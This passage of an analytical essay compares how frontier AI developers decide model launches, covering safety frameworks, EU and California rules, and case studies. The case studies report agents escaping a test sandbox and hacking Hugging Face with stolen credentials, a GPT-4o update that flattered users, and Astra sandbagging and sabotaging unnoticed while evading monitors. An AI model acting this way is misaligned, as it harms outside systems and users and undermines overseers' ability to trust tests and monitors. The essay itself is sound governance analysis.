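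On the other hand, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still satisfy the third condition, so its minimum depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model. Other developers could reason the same way, each correctly saying that it added little to the risk, until there were five weak models instead of one. If the original rival then fixed its model, the other four would still be weak. A good security exception has an expiry date, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards when the reason for lowering them has gone.

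OpenAI is also the judge of all three conditions, although the public acknowledgement at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

Rivals can also influence a decision less visibly. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. It could find safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

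### OpenAI's second framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) explained that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, while the new document applies the relevant parts to specific laws.

The second framework covers much smaller disasters. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers more kinds of risk, including loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

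The central step in OpenAI's process is the "systemic risk acceptance determination". OpenAI tests the model and places its capabilities in one of three tiers for each risk. It then estimates the residual risk after safeguards, based on the scale and probability of the harm, and adds a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding.

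That last requirement, which resembles the "Reopen if" line in an exception record, is probably the most useful part of the procedure. The weakest part is the acceptable level of risk, because the tiers describe only what a model can do, and OpenAI publishes no maximum for the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI hasn't defined tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach there exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

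The section on responsibility assigns duties to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance in the EU, where the Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how launch decisions are made, and under that framework the chief executive decides. The document doesn't specify what happens if the Irish directors think a risk is unacceptable and the chief executive disagrees.

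Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group can propose changes to this framework, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", and must publish those changes, with reasons, within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore change a rule on 1 March, launch a model under the new rule on 10 March, and not tell the public until 30 March.

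### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI modeled part of its procedure on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and acknowledges that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's teams assessed a model's capabilities and safeguards and sought comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided together whether to deploy the model. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Neither body had to approve a launch, but the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

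That version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave competition more weight. It dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't make a model safe enough in time, because it believed stopping alone would achieve little while others continued. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular public risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

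This is arguably more honest than a promise the company might not keep, and the reports give outsiders more evidence. But a promise to stop gives someone inside the company who objects a definite commitment to cite. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous now has to convince others about the risk, and possibly about what Anthropic's rivals would do.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptably low. Google releases the model only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council.

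A committee may be harder to pressure than one executive, but it is harder to hold to account, especially if outsiders can't tell which committee decided. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't list conditions for responding to a rival. It warned more generally that some safeguards do little for society unless other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. That gives Google at least as much freedom as OpenAI, with no duty to announce when it uses that freedom.

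### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, internal and outside experts contribute to the risk assessment, and senior managers review it. Meta committed to withholding any model that reached the "high" risk level until safeguards reduced the risk, and to stopping development of any that reached "critical".

In August 2025, xAI instead set numerical limits. One was that a deployed model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can check such a rule, and no manager can reinterpret it in the last week before launch. But the limit is generous. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether a model passes also depends on which questions xAI includes in the test.

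Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 is unrelated to OpenAI's framework of the same name. Under Microsoft's framework, the executives in charge of the company's AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to deploy a model that has reached a high-risk level.

The table dates the procedures for the companies other than OpenAI, because they revise their frameworks often.

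| Developer | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can delay | Exceptions and rule changes | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Leadership, the board and its safety committee | Leadership can reject advice and decides on changes; rival clause with three conditions | Test results, safeguards and reasons for major launches |
| Anthropic (2025 procedure) | Internal teams, with outside comments | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Both of them; the board through its authority over the chief executive | Board approves changes after consulting the trust | Test results; public risk reports since February 2026 |
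| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Internal teams, which prepare a safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body | Google revises the framework; safeguards may depend on rivals | Framework and model reports |
| Meta (February 2025) | Internal and outside experts | Senior managers | Senior managers | Meta revises the framework | Framework and information about released models |
| xAI (August 2025) | Staff, using numerical tests | Company management | Company management | xAI revises the framework | Framework and model reports |
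| Microsoft (February 2025) | Internal teams | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | The same executives | Microsoft revises the framework | Framework and information about its models |

In every row, the people who can accept the risk work for the company or sit on its board. Outside assessors have gained more access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They may find problems that employees miss, but under the Preparedness Framework an outside opinion is only part of the evidence.

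### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI took the phrase "systemic risk acceptance determination" from the Code.

Under the Code, a company must define in advance which risks it will accept. It must determine whether a model's risks are acceptable before it goes ahead with developing, selling or using the model. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this rule. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act by other means.

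The Code makes the launch decision a legal duty, though each company still defines "acceptable" risk for itself. A company can breach this duty by not determining whether the risk is acceptable, or by launching after determining that it isn't. It's much harder to prove that a company set its limit too high, particularly if the limit is in words rather than numbers.

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market.

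The rival clause could cause a problem because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival, a model covered by the EU rules would still need a finding that its risks were acceptable.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

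Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty for breaching its own published framework, so a safety reviewer who objects that a deployment would break the framework now has a legal argument as well as a moral one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't set a level of acceptable risk.

It also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. Its promise to halt development at Critical and its conditions for responding to a rival are in the Preparedness Framework, which it has not designated. A court might treat parts of both as binding, because the Frontier Governance Framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. But a company that wants to limit its liability can put its most ambitious promises in a document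 that isn't its legal framework.

Only California's attorney general can seek the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity or a court's finding that a company lied would probably cost it much more than the penalty.

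The whistleblower rules may matter more. If an employee works on serious safety risks, a developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has violated the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and regularly inform senior officers and directors, so an objection can reach the board without the chief executive's permission. But an engineer in another department who notices the same danger may not be protected.

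In August 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Pacing our model development* amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. This would extend the law's reach to well before a launch.

### Whether an outsider can stop a launch

Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission can intervene if it learns of a serious risk, but it would have to gather evidence quickly to act before launch. Its power covers only the EU market, so a company could still release the model elsewhere. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties after a violation.

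The US federal government considered an executive order on voluntary review of AI models before release. CIO Dive reported that President Trump scrapped the order in May 2026, on the day he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

An outsider who acts after the launch can still limit the damage if people use the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. A recall does much less if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because people who have downloaded them can keep running the model on their own computers.

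## AI launches in which safety objections were overruled, missed or upheld

Under the written rules, a developer's managers make the final decision on a launch, but the rules can't show how managers respond to objections. The evidence comes from a handful of episodes since 2022, most of them at OpenAI. The companies have described some of these themselves, while others are known mainly from press reports.

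### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review their most capable models. In 2023 Microsoft told the British government that the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into another product. Microsoft said they had already used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

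The New Yorker later reported that the first members of the public to use GPT-4 got it without that review. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested the model in India through Bing in 2022 without telling users. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the board. The journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

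Microsoft's statements from 2023 don't settle whether the New Yorker's account is accurate. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft said in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, but that goes back only to early February. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had been testing the chatbot in public since November 2022, which supports part of the New Yorker's account but doesn't establish who had approved the test.

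Semafor quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as saying that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing the chatbot. Microsoft's own staff could have done that assessment even if the company skipped the joint board. The board could also have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test.

When Microsoft released the chatbot more widely in February 2023, it behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited each one to five turns. Users in the November test had already run into similar problems. A limited release is supposed to produce such warnings, but they help only if they reach someone who can delay the next stage. A joint board can't do that if one partner can launch without its approval.

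### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage.

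OpenAI checked its updates in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Expert testers talked to the model to assess its behaviour. Safety tests checked mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, but also how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide. Failing these safety tests could block a launch. A small number of users also tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions with users' reactions to the old one. OpenAI had tests for deception and made-up facts too, but used them more to track progress than to block launches.

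The April update did well in the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers couldn't point to a requirement the model had failed.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. It launched the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". The account doesn't name who made the decision.

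The users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the trial were poor evidence on this question, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' doubts didn't depend on these ratings, so they deserved more weight than such vague doubts normally would.

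The update also combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Reviewers who look at software flaws one at a time can miss a dangerous chain of them in the same way.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could do both because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

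OpenAI then changed its rules, promising to treat deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Under the new rule, a tester with a vague doubt can argue that it should block the launch, but someone still has to decide which doubts are serious enough, and OpenAI didn't publish a threshold.

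### Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic objected to a general release of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws. The company argued that people could exploit the model if it were publicly available, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating*.

Defenders still benefited from the model while access was restricted. By late April 2026, Mozilla had fixed the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities the model found, the same ones Fedora's release meeting had to consider. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have used it to search for those flaws while Mozilla was still fixing them.

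The restriction also had a drawback, because security researchers without access couldn't use the model to check their own software. Its benefit was probably temporary. On 3 September, less than five months after the Firefox fixes, OpenAI broadly released a model it rated Critical for cyberattacks, though with limits on advanced security work. When rivals are close behind, a single developer can give defenders a head start of only some months by restricting its model.

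### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for their task. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests.

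OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored some of this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

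OpenAI does not mention any individual objector in its account. The concern came from the break-in and, separately, from tests of the new model Astra. OpenAI recorded its response in dated public announcements and acknowledged that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

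Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aim for a delay of a fixed length. OpenAI's hold on the large run worked roughly that way, much as a blocker stays open until engineers fix the flaw. Unlike with a blocker, though, OpenAI wrote the requirements during the hold and then judged for itself that it had met them.

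### The "Critical" rating and the release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

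At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until a Critical standard exists. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted after the 2025 revision that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI responded more narrowly in August, pausing only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

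Whether it was enough depends on how strictly one reads the rule. OpenAI could argue that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, only that it couldn't rule this out. It could also argue that the security requirements it announced that day were the missing standard, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. But OpenAI's other framework, which covers its legal duties, describes treating models as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. Under that approach, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until a standard existed.

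The rule is part of the problem because a company that must stop until it has written a standard can restart by writing one. The framework sets no minimum time and requires no outside approval.

Further tests supported the rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke into a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results from Irregular, an outside security company. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test sets, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue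 for a lower rating, but it chose Critical.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It based the decision on safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because some prompts still got through, OpenAI also relies on separate systems that scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Four outside companies tried to defeat the combined safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find such methods, which it then took steps to block. One part of that effort used computing equivalent to running a single chip for an estimated 200,000 hours. OpenAI also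 limited access for the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend it to vetted defenders.

OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether Astra would attack systems without being told to. The test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding systems open to attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the shortcut in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks at OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the released model, OpenAI added monitors that read its reasoning and can stop a task.

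Monitoring is the weakest part of this case. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also acknowledged that a harmful action can happen before a monitor intervenes. These findings affect the other evidence too, because a model that can hide its abilities or intentions during a test could look safer than it is. OpenAI replied that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

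The system card includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The summary contains a good deal of evidence that readers can check, but no information on whether any member of the group disagreed.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

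The three gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

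OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but about violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It didn't say what the information was.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing safety work OpenAI had asked for, and OpenAI may enforce that rule more strictly when a disclosure embarrasses it. Knowing how the company treats other employees who break the same rule would help. If an engineer who sent similar material to a supplier got only a warning, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely.

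The dispute also isn't about a particular launch, so it can't show how OpenAI's managers treat a reviewer who wants to hold one. But it may make other employees less willing to speak up, whichever account is true. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reported that the researchers feared such a "chilling" effect. An employee considering telling METR about a problem may keep quiet because three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over outside contacts. California's SB 53 might not protect that employee, because METR isn't one of the recipients it covers.

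The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. These monitors may find problems without an employee having to report them, though employees will often know where to look.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting.

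### What the cases share

In several of these cases, the relevant rule was missing or easy to avoid. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and no published safeguards standard for a Critical model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board, but Microsoft could reportedly launch without it.

OpenAI also tightened its rules only after something went wrong. It made behaviour problems a reason to block launches after the GPT-4o update reached users, and extended its monitoring after agents broke into Hugging Face. In its accounts of GPT-4o and Astra, OpenAI attributes the decisions to "we" or to the company's leadership, whereas under a software launch gate a named person would have signed off on them.

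### Which objections become public

These cases aren't a fair sample of launch decisions, because outsiders heard about each one for a particular reason.

| Case | What happened to the concern | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice | Journalists obtained documents and interviews |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI trusted users' ratings over testers' doubts | The update went wrong in public, and OpenAI explained why |
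| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic restricted access | Anthropic argued publicly for the restriction |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed parts of the work, then released the model with more safeguards | OpenAI announced the delay |
| ChatGPT erotica | OpenAI dismissed the executive who objected, for a disputed reason | A newspaper reported the dismissal |

Suppose reviewers at a developer object to 20 launches, and managers uphold 15 of the objections and overrule 5. Three of the overruled objections become public, because a product fails or someone talks to a journalist, but only one of the upheld objections does. Outsiders who know of only these four cases might conclude that managers overrule 75% of objections, when the real figure is 25%.

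The bias can also favour the company, which has reason to announce a pause that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about an objection it rejected. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Axios listed four senior people with current or past roles in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, but people leave jobs for many reasons, so these departures don't prove that the company rejected their objections.

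Cases where developers quietly delay or cancel a launch over safety objections are also hard to count. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Other developers may have done the same without announcing it, or dropped a product so early that nobody outside the company knew it existed.

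Sound approvals get the least attention, because no journalist will write about a launch that went well despite a tester's doubts. This makes even the best-documented case, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, hard to judge. OpenAI released five major updates to the model in about a year, and its testers may have thought that several of them felt slightly off. If testers often had such doubts about harmless updates, launching the April update was a reasonable risk that turned out badly, but if they rarely did, OpenAI ignored a strong warning. In its account of the update, OpenAI didn't report how often testers had raised similar doubts before.

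## Applying the software gate to a frontier AI deployment

A frontier AI developer could use most of a software launch gate for a model it runs on its own servers, but it would have to adapt nearly every part. Much less of the gate works if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model.

| Part of the gate | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights | What decides the answer |
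|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | Works if changed | Works if changed | It must cover safeguards as well as capabilities |
| Evidence | Works if changed | Works if changed | Tests can miss what a model can do, and the model may notice them |
| Exception with an expiry date | Works if changed | Fails | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Compensating control | Works if changed | Mostly fails | Most controls run on the developer's servers |
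| Register | Works as it is | Works, but entries never close | It is only a list |
| Risk owner | Fails on its own | Fails on its own | The person signing bears almost none of the loss |
| Escalation | Works if changed | Works if changed | It must end with someone who gains little from the launch |
| Veto | Works if changed | Works if changed, before release only | Everyone with a veto may work for the developer |

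### Setting the bar

Like a bug bar, AI developers' frameworks state in advance which capabilities require safeguards, but they are vaguer about how good the safeguards must be. AI Lab Watch criticised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for not specifying a level of assurance for its safeguards, which made the framework less of a commitment. OpenAI sets a threshold for how well each safeguard must work only when it is preparing a particular deployment. A proper bar would include those thresholds, and the developer would publish them before testing the model.

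A developer also needs to write the requirements for the next capability level before a model reaches it. OpenAI hadn't done this when Astra approached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the company's framework dates from 2023.

Some developers might prefer a risk threshold, which is a limit on the chance of a particular harm. For example, a developer could refuse to launch a model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to over 50 deaths. This is closer to what the public cares about than a list of capabilities, and it would allow comparisons with dams or chemical plants. But someone would have to estimate the chance without historical data, and a team that wants to launch could easily argue for a lower estimate.

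The developer can avoid this problem by using the risk threshold only when writing the bar. Specialists would argue beforehand about which capabilities and safeguard results keep the risk under the threshold. At launch, the reviewer would only compare the results with the bar. Microsoft made much the same change when it replaced DREAD scores with a table.

### Why the evidence is weaker

Neil Farrow could prove the document-sharing flaw by opening someone else's file. A test can likewise prove that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but proving that it can't is much harder. OpenAI uses some tests to help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, yet it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. An unchanged model can therefore cross a threshold months after launch.

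A safeguard that withstands 300 test attacks could still fail 1% of the time, because one with that failure rate would pass 300 independent tests about once in 20 tries. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 attacks would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Real attackers also choose whichever method works best, so even 30,000 tests would help little if none of them used that method.

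Unlike ordinary software, some AI models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in tests it detects, and it detects 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. The model will then pass a gate with a limit of 2%.

When a model underperforms in tests, OpenAI's framework lets testers either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume the model is about as capable as it could plausibly be. Developers can also compare test results with records of ordinary use inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test.

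An AI developer makes only a handful of major launch decisions a year, so it has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than a software company, which can look back at hundreds of findings. If the developer's gate wrongly approves 1 launch in 20, there is a 60% chance that the first ten launches include no mistake. The developer should instead track things that happen often, such as whether monitors catch planted attacks and whether reviewers' predictions come true.

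Because a clean test proves little, several researchers want the developer to argue that a model is safe, rather than leave reviewers to find problems. This argument is called a safety case, and Google DeepMind requires one at its critical capability levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that safety cases must withstand challenge and that each applies only to a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support outside reviewers, encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

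A model should fail review if any step in its safety case lacks evidence, whereas a product with no findings passes a software gate. The drawback of safety cases is that the developer selects the evidence and writes the argument, and a long, well-written document can persuade a tired reviewer of something false. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs, but acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

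### Whose loss the signature covers

In the document-sharing example, the company bore a quarter of the loss from an attack. An AI developer might bear a much smaller share. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a disaster involving its model would cost the world $1 trillion. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they bear at most a tenth of the loss. An executive with $20 million in shares bears at most 0.002%.

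If a month's delay removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of this disaster, it would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, of which the owners would bear $10 million. A developer that would lose $50 million by waiting would therefore launch. Counting everyone's losses, it should wait, unless the delay also cost users more than $50 million.

Naming a risk owner for a frontier AI deployment is useful because outsiders then know whom to question, and a named person may read the safety case more carefully than an anonymous committee would. But this method of accepting risk relies on the signer having something to lose, and nobody at an AI developer could lose nearly as much as people outside the company could. Someone who represents those people also needs a say in whether to accept the risk.

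The escalation route has the same weakness if it ends with the chief executive, who probably has more to gain from the launch than anyone else. It should continue to a board committee, with the launch on hold until the committee answers. OpenAI's safety committee can already stop a launch. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about how it applies its Preparedness Framework, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to delay the launch while it investigates them.

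Banks and many other large companies divide risk management into three lines of defence. The people who run the business manage its risks, a separate risk team sets rules and checks their work, and internal auditors report to the board on whether the other two groups are doing their jobs. At an AI developer, the people building and launching the model would be the first line and the safety reviewers the second. The auditors would check that the safety reviewers received every test result, that the launch team answered each objection, and that exceptions were closed on time, but they wouldn't decide whether a model was safe.

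Most of this is ordinary office work that auditors can do without being experts in machine learning. It would also have caught some of the failures in the government audits of repair plans. But three groups can each relax because the other two are checking, and auditors who find perfect paperwork may reassure a board about a model that nobody understands. The model therefore needs outside testing as well as internal audit.

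The exception register needs the least adaptation. An AI developer will probably have few entries, but several may rely on the same safeguard.

### Risks before the launch

Unlike a document-sharing service, which can't leak customers' files until it launches, an AI model can do damage before launch, because the developer gives it tools and lets it run code during training and testing. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

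The Hugging Face break-in came from a model that no customer had used. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, says the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. It argues that at every step before that, OpenAI's staff had made safety decisions about how closely to supervise a model of unknown ability, what to do on discovering that agents were coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. A gate on the public release would have come too late to affect any of these decisions.

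A developer therefore needs gates before it starts or continues a large training run, before staff use the model widely, before outsiders get access, and before it publishes any weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

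The report also says that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research systems within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI said in August that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaced a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the order could come about an hour after the concern surfaces. If the Hugging Face agents worked at a steady pace for 48 hours, they took about 350 actions an hour. A developer would therefore limit the damage more by shortening that hour than by shortening the 35 seconds.

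### An exception for a hosted model

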